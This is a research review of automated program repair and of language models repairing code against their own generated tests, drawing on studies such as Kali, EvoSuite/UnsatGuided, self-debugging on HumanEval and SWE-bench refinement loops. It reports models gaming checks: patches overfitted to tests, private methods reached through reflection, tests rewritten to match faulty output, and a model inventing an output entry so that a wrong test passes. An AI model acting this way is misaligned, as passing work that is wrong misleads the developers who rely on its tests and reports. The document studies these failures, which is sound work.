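AE is a related tool that searches in a fixed order instead of at random. The last column counts patches that only remove a piece of code or leave a function or the program early, even if they look more complicated. Tools produce such patches when only one test uses a faulty feature, because removing the feature then removes the failure. In libtiff, a check against integer overflow was rejecting valid input. One test failed because of this, but no test made sure that the check caught real overflows, so the tools deleted it. That reopened a security hole that an attacker could use to run code remotely.

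Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much the elaborate search contributed. Kali deletes statements, makes conditions always true or always false, and inserts early returns. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the other tools.

They also tested whether better tests would help. They repaired the faulty test scripts, added a test to expose each incorrect GenProg patch, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it produced none. In the previous section's terms, the new tests lowered f, the chance that an incorrect patch passes, but p, the chance that a patch is correct, was close to zero. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely express the right edit. A later tool with a richer set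 of edits could in principle generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have generated only three of those patches. Most of these defects also had a single failing test, so a candidate's score barely changed until it passed everything, which gave the search little guidance.

Qi and colleagues observed that the same weak test suites can serve human developers well enough, because developers understand the application and want the patch to be right. They concluded that a repair tool needs information besides the tests.

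### Tests that record the bug

Tests generated automatically to reduce overfitting still need a source for their expected results. In *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when that source is the buggy program itself. This is the closest earlier version of the problem that repair agents now face.

The repair tool, Nopol, fixes faulty or missing `if` conditions in Java. It runs the tests to find the value the condition must have in each case, then uses a constraint solver to build an expression that produces those values. The extra tests came from EvoSuite, which searches for inputs that exercise as much of the code as possible and records what the program currently returns as the expected result. Developers normally use such tests to check whether a later change alters behaviour that already works.

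When EvoSuite generates tests from a buggy program, some of them expect the buggy output. Yu and colleagues give the example of an `add` function that wrongly subtracts when its first argument is 10. For the inputs 5 and 5, EvoSuite would write a valid test that expects 10, but for 10 and 8 it would write one that expects 2. A correct patch must fail that second test, so a repair tool that requires patches to pass it must preserve the bug.

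The study classifies overfitting by which inputs the patch gets wrong. In incomplete fixing, the patch still fails on some of the inputs that triggered the bug. In regression introduction, it fails on inputs that the buggy version handled correctly. A patch can do both. The django-13512 patch described earlier was an incomplete fix, and the revised JSONField patch introduced a regression.

The researchers wrote a procedure called UnsatGuided to remove tests that record the buggy behavior as correct. It adds the generated tests one at a time and reruns Nopol after each. If Nopol can no longer find a patch within twice its original time, UnsatGuided treats the new test as contradicting the others and discards it.

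A simplified version of their example shows where this fails. A function should add 1 to whole numbers from 1 to 7 and subtract 1 from all others, but the buggy version also subtracts at 5, 6 and 7. The developers' tests cover 0, 1, 6 and 8. Nopol may then produce the condition "greater than 0 and less than 7", which leaves 7 wrong. If EvoSuite generates tests at 5 and 7, both record the wrong subtraction. Nopol can build only a single range in this example, and no range contains 1 and 6 but not 5, so UnsatGuided discards the test at 5. It keeps the test at 7 because the incomplete patch passes it. The correct condition then fails that test.

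### What the added tests prevented

Yu and colleagues tried this on 224 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java projects. Nopol on its own produced patches for 42 of them, but only two patches were correct. The researchers scored the patches with EvoSuite's tests again, but took the expected results from the developers' fixed version. The tests exposed 26 of the 40 incorrect patches: 13 were incomplete fixes and 19 introduced regressions (six did both). The other 14 passed every test, and the researchers found they were wrong only by reading them.

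Adding generated tests during repair reduced regressions in 16 of the 19 patches that had them, and eliminated them in six. It had little overall effect on incomplete fixes, improving two, worsening two and leaving nine unchanged. Both patches that were already correct stayed correct. In 21 of 30 runs on another bug, the added tests turned an incorrect patch into a correct one.

In 17 cases, EvoSuite generated tests that recorded the bug as expected behaviour. UnsatGuided removed all of these tests in four cases, but in those four Nopol's original patch already handled the affected inputs correctly. In the other 13, the original patch still got some of those inputs wrong, and UnsatGuided kept some or all of the misleading tests. The developers' tests can contradict a wrong test only if they already specify the behaviour in question. Yu and colleagues argue that this limit applies to any method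 that takes its expected results from the buggy program.

An earlier version of the study, *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017), reached a more negative conclusion because it measured only whether incorrect patches became correct. It also tried selection with jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg. jGenProg collected as many passing patches as it could in two hours, and the researchers kept the one that failed the fewest generated tests. This favours patches that change little, so it can count against a patch that fixes more of the bug. jGenProg alone had produced patches for 27 bugs, five of them correct. With selection, none of the 22 incorrect patches was replaced by a correct one in any of 30 runs, and one of the five correctly patched bugs got a correct patch in only five runs. Some of that loss may be due to jGenProg's randomness, since each run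 started a new search.

Other researchers used new tests only to judge finished patches, and dealt with the missing expected results in other ways. Yu and colleagues describe three such methods. DiffTGen looks for inputs on which the patch changes the program's behaviour and asks a person for the correct output. The other two work without the correct output. Opad runs the patched program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes and memory errors, which are wrong whatever the program is meant to do. Patch-Sim estimates whether a patch is correct from the similarity between records of the program's execution.

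### Expected results from prose

A language model can supply a test's expected result without a person or a correct program. From an issue, or just from the function name `add`, it can infer that 10 and 8 should give 18. Its tests can therefore fail on the buggy version and guide the repair towards inputs that the program still handles incorrectly, which EvoSuite's tests could not do. Later experiments still separate the tests used for repair from those used for scoring, as Smith and colleagues did, but a model writes the repair tests.

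Expected results that come from a model can also be wrong in a new way. EvoSuite's wrong tests all matched the buggy code's behaviour, so a patch that really changed the faulty behaviour would fail them. A model's wrong test can instead pass a wrong patch, because both can rest on the same misreading, as discussed earlier. An agent also usually can't compare doubtful tests with a developer's test for the bug, the way UnsatGuided did.

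## Experiments in which a model repairs code against its own tests

Two controlled studies measured how much models gain and lose by repairing code against their own tests, one on short programming problems and the other on issues from real repositories. They used GPT-4o (the May 2024 version for the short problems) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are all now several generations old. Work from 2026 repeats parts of these experiments with newer models.

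### True tests and self-written tests

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked four models to write a program from a problem description, and then ten tests from the same description. The problems came from HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming contest problems. The researchers scored the programs for HumanEval and MBPP with the extended tests of HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

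If the program passed all ten tests, the loop ended. Otherwise the model received feedback and wrote a new version, for up to two rounds. With a bare verdict, the model learned only that its program was wrong. Detailed feedback also included a failing test's input, its expected output and the program's actual output, or the error message if the program crashed. In a control experiment, the same loop used the benchmark's own tests, whose expected outputs are correct.

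The table shows the percentage of HumanEval+ problems solved after two rounds.

| Model | First attempt | True tests, details | Own tests, verdict only | Own tests, details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 86.6 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 79.3 | 75.6 |

With details from true tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 89.0% to 94.5%. With details from its own tests, it fell to 79.3%. All four models scored below their first attempt when they relied on their own tests, whether they received bare verdicts or details. The results on MBPP+ were more mixed. GPT-4o gained one point with bare verdicts and did not change with details, while Llama 3 70B lost 7.4 points with details.

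With true tests, the models solved one to three more HumanEval+ problems when given details than when given only verdicts. With their own tests, where the details might be wrong, they solved two to twelve fewer.

The control probably overstates the benefit of true tests. In that experiment, scores on the extended tests never fell from one round to the next, while scores on the original tests sometimes did. This suggests that the extended tests both guided the repairs and scored them. If so, the loop never changed a program that already passed the scoring tests, and the score could not fall. Still, the control shows that these models could act on correct feedback, so a general inability to debug does not explain their losses.

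### Why the loop broke correct programs

On HumanEval, 98% of GPT-4o's test inputs were valid and 90% of its expected outputs were correct. But a program had to pass all ten tests, and only 59% of GPT-4o's test suites were wholly correct. The share was 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and below half for the other two models. If GPT-4o's errors had fallen at random, only about 34% of its suites would have been wholly correct. The errors were therefore concentrated in certain problems, which could happen if GPT-4o misread those problems' descriptions or if their expected outputs were hard to calculate.

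Chen, Tao and colleagues sorted the first programs by whether they were correct and whether they passed the model's own tests. The figures are percentages of all programs.

| Model and benchmark | Correct, passes | Correct, fails (false failure) | Wrong, fails (true failure) | Wrong, passes (false pass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 54.3 | 33.5 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 52.4 | 24.9 | 15.3 | 7.4 |
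| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 13.6 | 32.4 | 51.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HumanEval | 51.2 | 37.8 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, LiveCodeBench | 15.6 | 40.2 | 43.3 | 0.9 |

On HumanEval, more than three quarters of GPT-4o's failing programs were correct. On LiveCodeBench, true failures outnumbered false ones. (A sentence in the paper has this last comparison the wrong way round, but the figure and the explanation that follows it agree with the table.)

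The balance matters because only failing programs go back for revision. Suppose a revision fixes a wrong program with probability a and breaks a correct one with probability b. One round then changes the share of correct programs by

(true failures × a) − (false failures × b)

For GPT-4o on HumanEval, this is positive only if a is more than 3.4 times b. On LiveCodeBench, a only needs to be more than 0.63 times b. A model with the same repair skills can therefore lose on one benchmark and gain on the other, as GPT-4o did after one round of bare verdicts, when its score fell 0.6 points on HumanEval+ and rose 3.3 points on LiveCodeBench. None of the other three models gained overall on LiveCodeBench with either kind of feedback.

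GPT-4o's tests passed only 30% of its correct programs on LiveCodeBench, compared with 62% on HumanEval. Revision still did less harm on LiveCodeBench, because most first attempts were wrong and so most programs that failed the tests were incorrect. Chen, Tao and colleagues also split these results by difficulty. On easy problems, GPT-4o had 56.6% false failures (correct programs that failed its tests) and 8.8% true failures (incorrect programs that failed them). The figures were 28.0% and 64.6% on medium problems, and 6.0% and 91.4% on hard problems.

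On the hard problems, every program that passed the tests written by its own model was incorrect. There were few such programs, between one and three for each of the four models.

The scores also give a lower bound on b. One round of detailed feedback lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's HumanEval+ score by 7.9 points. Correct programs that failed their tests made up 37.8% of the total, so Claude must have broken at least a fifth of these programs, and more if it fixed any wrong programs in the same round.

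In one example, GPT-4o replaced a correct program with a wrong one because its own test was wrong. The function `can_arrange` should return the largest index at which an element is smaller than the one before it. GPT-4o's first program searched from the end of the list and correctly returned 4 for the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, but its test expected 1. GPT-4o then reinterpreted the task as returning the first such index and reversed the search. The new program still gives the right answers for both examples in the problem description because neither contains more than one such index.

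Writing more tests gave slightly worse results. When GPT-4o wrote 20 tests per HumanEval problem instead of ten, the share of test suites in which every test was correct fell from 59% to 48%, partly because the extra tests covered harder cases. Its HumanEval+ score after one detailed round of repair fell from 84.1% to 83.5%, a difference of one problem.

### Feedback without expected outputs

Since the expected output is the least reliable part of a self-written test, Chen, Tao and colleagues tried feedback that leaves it out. They divided each program into blocks, which are stretches of code without branches, and recorded the variables before and after each block. The model received the test's input and this execution trace, but wasn't told whether the test passed. It had to explain each block, decide from the problem description whether the program was correct, and either return it unchanged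 or fix it. In the `can_arrange` case, GPT-4o followed the trace to the answer 4, judged it correct and kept its program.

After two rounds, all four models had gained between 0.5 and 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench. On HumanEval+, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen each finished 0.6 points (one problem) above their first attempt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished 1.8 points below its first attempt.

The paper concludes that traces consistently outperform feedback from test results. That holds for each model's average over the three benchmarks, though GPT-4o did better on LiveCodeBench with only pass/fail verdicts. Compared with no debugging, traces raised the same average by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 0.9 for Qwen, but lowered it slightly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Traces helped mainly by avoiding the damage that wrong expected outputs caused.

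A trace cannot correct a misreading either, because the model still judges the program against its own understanding of the description. Chen, Tao and colleagues also leave open how to record and present a useful trace when a bug involves many files.

### The missing comparison with trying again

These experiments compare each revised program with the first attempt, but not with a new program written from scratch after the first one failed. Some of the gain with true tests may therefore have come simply from having another try.

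*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested repair feedback on small code models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a placebo, it used a notice that the attempt was wrong, with no other information. Execution feedback had no detectable benefit over this notice. The 1.5-billion and 3-billion models were less likely to succeed when they saw the failed program than when they started afresh, while at 7 billion the two approaches were about equally likely to succeed. The paper attributes the penalty to anchoring, in which the model stays too close to its earlier program, and measures it by the similarity between consecutive attempts.

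The result may not carry over to stronger models. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another placebo-controlled study of small code models, notes that the evidence in favour of feedback comes mainly from stronger models or from models trained to use it. The comparison with fresh attempts is missing for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their losses with self-written tests are easier to interpret, because their scores fell below a baseline with no second attempt.

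### Refining patches in real repositories

*Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines false passes on 449 repository issues from SWE-bench Verified. Its title refers to the experiment on student programs by Smith and colleagues. For each issue, Agentless produced a patch and e-Otter++ generated a test, using either Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o.

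e-Otter++ puts considerable effort into its tests. It writes several candidates, some from reworded versions of the issue, runs them and uses the results to improve them. It then picks one, partly by running the candidates on trial patches. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 63% of its tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the reference fix.

In each round of the refinement loop, the model first acts as a critic and decides whether to edit the code or the test. It reads the test, the functions that the patch changed, and the logs of the test's runs on the buggy and patched versions. Along with its decision, it names the line it suspects, the relevant line of the issue and any other function to read. The model then makes the edit using this information and whichever of the code or test it is not editing.

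When the new pair still does not give the required result, a score determines whether the loop keeps it or returns to the previous pair:

Reward(c_old, c_new, T) = ⅓ isFail(T, c_old) + ⅓ isPass(T, c_new) + ⅓ coverage(c_old, c_new, T)

T is the generated test, c_old is the buggy version and c_new is the patched version. The first term adds a third if the test fails on the buggy version, and the second adds a third if it passes on the patched version. Coverage is the fraction of the patch's added and deleted lines that the test runs. The loop keeps the new pair if its score is higher.

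No term in this formula depends on the issue, so a patch and a test based on the same misreading of it can still get the full score of 1. Coverage also doesn't affect when the loop stops, so a patch can succeed even if the test never runs half of it.

The results before and after refinement were as follows.

| Model | Stage | Patches that pass the generated test | Of these, pass the hidden tests | Of these, fail the hidden tests | Overfitting rate |
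|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before | 229 | 179 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After | 251 | 187 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | Before | 176 | 118 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | After | 198 | 127 | 71 | 35.9% |

For Claude, 220 pairs entered the loop and 22 reached a pass. Of those 22 patches, eight passed the hidden tests and 14 failed. One of the eight had already been correct before refinement, and two other patches went from correct to incorrect, so the net gain was five resolved tasks, about 1% of the 449.

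Some of the false passes came from code that fitted the test too narrowly. One issue in Astropy, an astronomy library, was about inconsistent handling of quotation marks. The refined patch called Python's text-replacement function three times in a row, which satisfied the generated test but did not solve the general problem. In other cases the model used reflection, a way for a program to inspect itself while running, to reach private methods that other code is not supposed to call. Ahmed and colleagues consider this a security risk.

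### Did refinement cause the overfitting?

The share of wrong patches among those that pass the generated test rose from 21.8% to 25.5% because refinement added a small group of passing patches with a high error rate. The original 229 passing patches never entered the refinement loop, and 50 of them were wrong at both stages, so the rise doesn't show that refinement made patches worse.

The patches that entered the loop came from harder tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Agentless resolves 50.8% of the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark. If the rate was similar on the 449 tasks, about 228 of the first patches were correct. Of those, 179 had already passed the generated test, so only about 49 of the 220 patches that entered the loop (22%) would have been correct at that point, compared with 78% of the patches that passed at once. It is unsurprising, then, that a larger share of the patches that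 passed later were incorrect.

At least 12 of the 14 wrong patches were already wrong before refinement, since only two patches went from correct to incorrect, but after refinement they passed the generated test. This is a problem for a developer who relies on that test, because it no longer reveals that these patches are wrong. The study has no control to show whether refinement produces more false passes than ordinary retrying. Such a control would involve generating fresh patches for the same 220 tasks until equally many passed, then comparing the shares that were wrong.

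Under the formula for gains and losses, this estimate means the loop fixed seven of about 171 wrong patches and broke two of about 49 correct ones, a rate of 4% in both cases. It fixed more patches than it broke because wrong patches were more than three times as common as correct ones, much as with GPT-4o on the medium LiveCodeBench problems. These rates are rough because they rest on very few cases and on an assumed number of correct patches.

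The initial 21.8% measures how often a wrong patch happened to pass the e-Otter++ test. Agentless did not use that test to write or choose its patches, so they could not have overfitted to it. On the same estimate, about 79% of correct patches and 23% of wrong ones passed the tests, close to the 80% and 20% assumed in the worked example of resampling.

The rate also combines false passes from tests that cover too little, as in the Django JSONField case, with those from tests that check for the wrong behaviour. Running each test on the reference fix would help distinguish the two, since a test that checks for the wrong behaviour would usually fail there. The distinction matters because the model needs to write more tests in the first case and interpret the issue better in the second.

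Some false passes may involve changed code that the generated test never ran. On average, the test ran 95% of the changed lines in patches that also passed the hidden tests, and 90% in patches that failed them. But the averages are close, and a test can run a line without checking what it does. The JSONField test, for example, ran the call to `json.dumps` but could not reveal how it handled a tuple key.

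### Hiding the test and revealing the true one

If a model tailors its patch to the test, hiding the test should reduce overfitting. Ahmed and colleagues tried this, first withholding the test but keeping the critic's hints, such as the suspect line. They then withheld the hints too, so the model knew only that the current pair had not given the required result.

| Model | What the model received | Newly passing patches | Pass the hidden tests | Fail the hidden tests |
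|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Test and hints | 22 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hints only | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Neither | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | Test and hints | 22 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Hints only | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | Neither | 16 | 5 | 11 |

Fewer patches passed, as expected, but most of those that did were still wrong. With neither the test nor the hints, 57% of Claude's newly passing patches and 69% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. The groups are too small to show whether hiding the test changed these percentages.

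The share of wrong patches is high even when the model cannot see the test. The model then cannot write code for the test's particular input, but it can keep changing the patch until something passes, which works much like resampling. Hiding the test also cannot prevent a misreading shared by the test and the patch, and it has no effect on the 50 wrong Claude patches that passed before refinement began.

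In another trial, the researchers replaced the generated test with the developers' own fail-to-pass tests and kept only the regression tests hidden. This is impossible for an open issue, but it shows how the loop behaves with a correct target. Among the patches that passed the revealed tests, 13 of Claude's 223 (5.8%) and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 (11.3%) failed a regression test.

These rates are much lower than with generated tests, but part of the drop comes from the experiment's design. The revealed tests no longer count as hidden, so a patch has fewer hidden tests to fail. A patch written narrowly for the developers' test would also look correct, and Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure overfitting to those tests.

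The loop did not repair many more patches with correct tests than with generated ones. With correct tests, 25 more Claude patches passed, compared with 22 with generated tests, and Ahmed and colleagues report 14 more resolved tasks. Better tests made a pass more trustworthy, but the model still could not fix most of the remaining issues within 15 rounds.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

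The experiment on short problems found large losses and the repository experiment found a small gain, even though the overfitting rate was lower on the short problems. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, only 4.5% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 21.8% in the repository study. Two rounds of detailed feedback from the HumanEval tests still lowered Claude's score by 9.7 points.

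The overfitting rate leaves out every patch that fails the generated test. On HumanEval, the damage came from false failures, in which correct programs failed the generated tests. The model then revised these programs and broke many of them. False passes were more visible in the repository study because the overfitting rate counts only them.

The repository study also used a different loop, in which a patch had to pass one carefully selected test instead of ten, and the critic could choose to change the test. Claude usually changed the code, but the loop reached a pass in only a tenth of cases, so it had little opportunity to replace good patches with bad ones. Because the tasks, models and tests also differed, it is unclear from the two studies which of these features limited the harm.

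### Results with models from 2026

Newer models make fewer mistakes in their tests, but the tests are not necessarily better at exposing the model's remaining errors. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that had to keep working after an upgrade of Python, Node.js or SQLite. Each model received the old program, the release notes and one typical input with its correct output. In a single reply, it wrote a new program and one to five tests with expected outputs. There was no repair round, so the results show what feedback a repair loop would have received.

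The models were GPT-5.6-luna (a low-cost version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6) and the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and qwen3.6-35b. The table includes only programs that ran without error on the typical input. A wrong program counts as passing if it satisfied both the model's own tests and the typical example.

| Model | Correct programs that failed the model's own tests | Wrong programs that passed | Correct before testing | Correct among those that passed |
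|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 of 176 (13%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 88% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 61 of 94 (65%) | 9 of 43 (21%) | 69% | 79% |
| qwen3.6-35b | 53 of 109 (49%) | 10 of 65 (15%) | 63% | 85% |

GPT-5.6-luna had by far the fewest false failures, but 65% of its 23 wrong programs passed its own tests. A pass therefore raised the chance that its program was correct only from 88% to 91%. This fits Iyengar's finding that a stronger model's errors are harder for tests to catch, although here the model also wrote the tests. The 65% is a rough estimate because the wrong programs came from only nine software changes.

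A failed test was also an unreliable sign that a program was wrong. GPT-5.6-luna's own tests rejected 23 correct programs and at most eight wrong ones. A repair loop would have sent back about three correct programs for repair for each wrong one, nearly the same ratio as for GPT-4o on HumanEval. The total harm could still be smaller than with GPT-4o, because far fewer programs would be sent back and a newer model may be better at recognising a mistaken test.

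Another part of the study suggests that the models' guesses at expected outputs are the main source of false failures. In this part, the models wrote only the test inputs, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues obtained the expected outputs by running the old program on the old software. The models could revise a repair once if it failed. Across four models with 456 attempts each, these tests blocked only one correct repair, and every model produced slightly more correct repairs than with the typical input alone. The number of wrong repairs that passed also fell, from 22 to 9 for GPT-5.6-luna and from 71 to 47 for gpt-oss-20b, but none of the reductions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

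The comparison is not exact, because in this part the models chose among prepared pieces of code instead of writing whole programs. The method also needs an old program that behaves correctly, but in ordinary repair the old program contains the bug. Yu and colleagues had the same problem with EvoSuite.

Revising code against self-written tests can lower a model's score on repository tasks. In an experiment by Tao and colleagues, a Qwen agent did worse after repairing patches against tests written by its own model, but it improved when the tests came from GPT-5.6.

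A more cautious loop produced better results on short tasks. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and four open-weight models on 119 tasks that required code to be both functional and secure. The model wrote one functional test and one security test before writing any code, and the system then froze the tests. The model saw the failure messages but not the tests, and had at most two attempts to repair its program. The system kept a repair only if it fixed a failing test without breaking a passing one.

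The system kept repairs to 291 programs. According to the benchmark's independent tests, 71 of them became both functional and secure, 11 stopped being both, and the other 209 did not change on this measure. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of programs that were both functional and secure rose from 89.4% without repair to 92.1% with it. The study did not compare repair with fresh attempts, so an extra try may explain some of the gain.

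At least 30 of the improved programs had failed to build at first, so many of the improvements did not depend on a guessed result. Repair broke programs more often where the tests were unreliable. It fixed 13 of gpt-oss-20b's programs and broke seven, each time because the model changed correct code to satisfy a generated security test.

The rule for keeping repairs does not protect against a wrong test. One task asked for the output of `ls -l`, a command that lists the contents of a directory. The generated test also required the directory's own name, which the command does not print. Gemma 4's original program was correct but failed this test. The model's repair added a made-up entry with the directory's name, and the system kept the repair because both generated tests now passed.

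## Experiments on tests written after seeing faulty code

A repair agent reads the buggy code before it writes a test, and often it has already written its patch too. The model may mistake what faulty code does for what the code should do, and write a test that the faulty code passes. Researchers can measure this directly by giving a model the same task with and without the faulty code and comparing the tests it writes.

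### How a test copies a fault

Suppose a function should return the longest word in a list, or `None` if the list is empty, and a model writes this version:

```python
def longest(words):
    best = ""
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > len(best):
            best = word
    return best
```

The function works for lists of words, but for an empty list it returns an empty string.

To write a test, the model chooses an input and predicts the output. If it tries only lists of words, all its tests are correct and pass, so the fault goes unnoticed. If it tries an empty list, it can get the expected output from the description, which gives `None`, or from tracing the code, which gives `""` because the loop never runs. A language model bases each word on everything in its context, including the code, so it may choose `""`.

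| Test | Faulty function | Correct function |
|---|---|---|
| `longest(["a", "bbb"])` returns `"bbb"` | Passes | Passes |
| `longest([])` returns `""` | Passes | Fails |
| `longest([])` returns `None` | Fails | Passes |

Only the last test detects the fault. The second does more harm than the first because it also rejects every correct patch. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) call tests like the second fault-enforcing in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*.

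*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) gives an example of a missing input, from the Java library Mockito. The bug appeared only when a program compared two references to the same non-null object. Claude's test compared only null values, which the buggy code handled correctly.

### The same faults with and without the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests that models write. They had five models write ten programs for each task in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, a set of harder tasks that use external libraries. They discarded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. For each task, they then kept the faulty program that failed the fewest tests.

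The models wrote tests under two conditions. In one, a model saw only the task description in a fresh conversation. In the other, the researchers inserted the faulty program into the conversation as the model's reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model then wrote the tests. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution.

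Tests written in a fresh conversation detected about 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the faulty code. The drop was statistically significant for all five models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), ranging from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B to 18 for GPT-4.1 mini. Both detection rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that are hard to expose.

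The researchers also put the faulty code directly in the prompt. Adding it to the description lowered detection by 13 points on average. Removing the description as well lowered it by only another two points, a drop that was not significant for any model. Once the code was visible, the models apparently relied on it and made little use of the description.

The researchers tried asking the models to summarise the code first, to reason step by step, or to check their tests with a series of questions. Tests written with each method still detected fewer faults than tests written from the description alone, by an average of 13 to 16 percentage points. On the MBPP tasks, the models wrote better tests even from a deliberately vague description than from the full description with the faulty code.

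*Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also tested what happens when the visible code is correct. It used 11 older models, from CodeLlama 7B to GPT-4, on 470 programming tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. The table shows averages across the three benchmarks. A test is correct if it passes on the reference solution, and only correct tests count towards detection.

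| What the model saw | Tests that were correct | Faulty programs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72% | 69% |
| Description and correct code | 74% | 78% |
| Description and faulty code | 47% | 63% |
| Correct code only | 62% | 64% |
| Faulty code only | 47% | 42% |

Adding faulty code to the description made far more of the tests wrong but lowered fault detection by only six points. A suite with several wrong tests can still include a correct one that exposes the fault. During repair, the wrong tests could still make correct code fail.

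When the faulty code was visible, a description raised detection from 42% to 63% in the older study but by only two points in the newer one. The choice of faults may explain part of this difference. Huang and colleagues picked wrong programs at random, so many of their faults were probably easier to expose.

They also found that, on average, models were misled less by their own code. Replacing correct code with faulty code reduced the share of correct tests by 17 points when the code came from elsewhere, and by 8.5 points when the model had written it. The results varied widely, however, and for GPT-4 on HumanEval, only its own faulty code reduced the share.

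### Wrong expected outputs

The newer study's controls suggest that seeing faulty code mainly harms the tests' expected outputs. The number of tests did not explain the difference in fault detection, since some prompting methods produced more tests but detected fewer faults. Coverage did not explain it either, because nearly all the suites ran more than 90% of the program's lines.

Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test used an input on which the faulty program and the reference solution gave different outputs. Tests written from the description alone were often the least likely to use such an input, yet they detected the most faults. This suggests that the models that saw the code often chose inputs that triggered the fault but expected the wrong output, though the researchers did not check the expected outputs directly.

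To find expected outputs copied from the buggy program, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, counted only tests that passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one. They required both results because a wrong expected output may match neither version, and many tests that pass on the buggy version use inputs for which both versions give the same output.

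The experiments used 318 Java methods with real bugs from Defects4J and 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. When the models saw the buggy method instead of the fixed one, they wrote significantly more tests that expected the buggy behaviour and fewer that exposed the bug. Seeing the buggy code also shifted the probabilities the models assigned to given tests towards those that expected the buggy behaviour.

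One of these methods, `StringUtils.equals`, should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters. The buggy version returned false when one was an ordinary string and the other a `StringBuilder`, Java's type for editable text. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the result to be false. The researchers then had a model write a short description of the method's purpose and used it in place of the code. This time the test required the result to be true and exposed the bug. Adding such a description while leaving the buggy code in the prompt did not produce a meaningful improvement.

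### Revising a test until it passes

Many test generators run each new test and revise it if it fails. When the code is faulty, this makes the tests more likely to copy its errors, because the easiest way to make a test pass is to change its expected output to whatever the program returns.

Charoosaei and colleagues studied this process on 145 past changes to the Python projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They inserted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model saw the code before and after the faulty change and had up to six rounds to write a test that ran the changed lines and passed.

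Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others were uninformative because they passed on both the faulty and the correct version, or failed on both. The usual rule of keeping only tests that pass on the current code would have discarded every test that revealed a fault, so the researchers kept the failing tests to count them.

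The percentages may not apply to repair agents, because the faults were artificial and the model had no issue report describing the intended behaviour. But an agent that edits a failing test until its own patch passes follows the same procedure.

### When seeing the code helps

In the table above, adding correct code to the description improved the tests, raising detection from 69% to 78%. The newer study's results suggest that even faulty code can help a model choose inputs.

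A test for a real repository also needs details that an issue seldom contains, such as function names and how to create the objects those functions accept. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the buggy method's signature and the class's fields and other methods in the prompt when they removed the method's body. When they did the same with correct code, the resulting tests failed to compile about as often as tests written from the full code, and had similar coverage.

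Repository code also makes the effect harder to measure. Huang and colleagues tried 993 tasks from SWE-bench and another collection of Python bugs, but could analyse only the 41 for which the models wrote any correct tests. When they counted only test suites in which every test was correct, models that had seen the fixed code detected 13.5% of bugs, and models that had seen the buggy code detected 7.1%. Two of the 11 models accounted for about four fifths of that difference. When they counted every correct test, the rates were much closer, at 35% and 31%.

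### From worse tests to worse patches

These experiments measure the quality of tests, not how often the tests mislead a repair run. Konstantinou and colleagues, for example, used only faulty programs, whereas many of an agent's patches are correct. A weak test does no harm if the patch is already correct, and an agent may ignore a wrong test, as mini-SWE-agent often did in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. A fall in detection from 25% to 14% therefore cannot be converted into a fall in the resolved rate.

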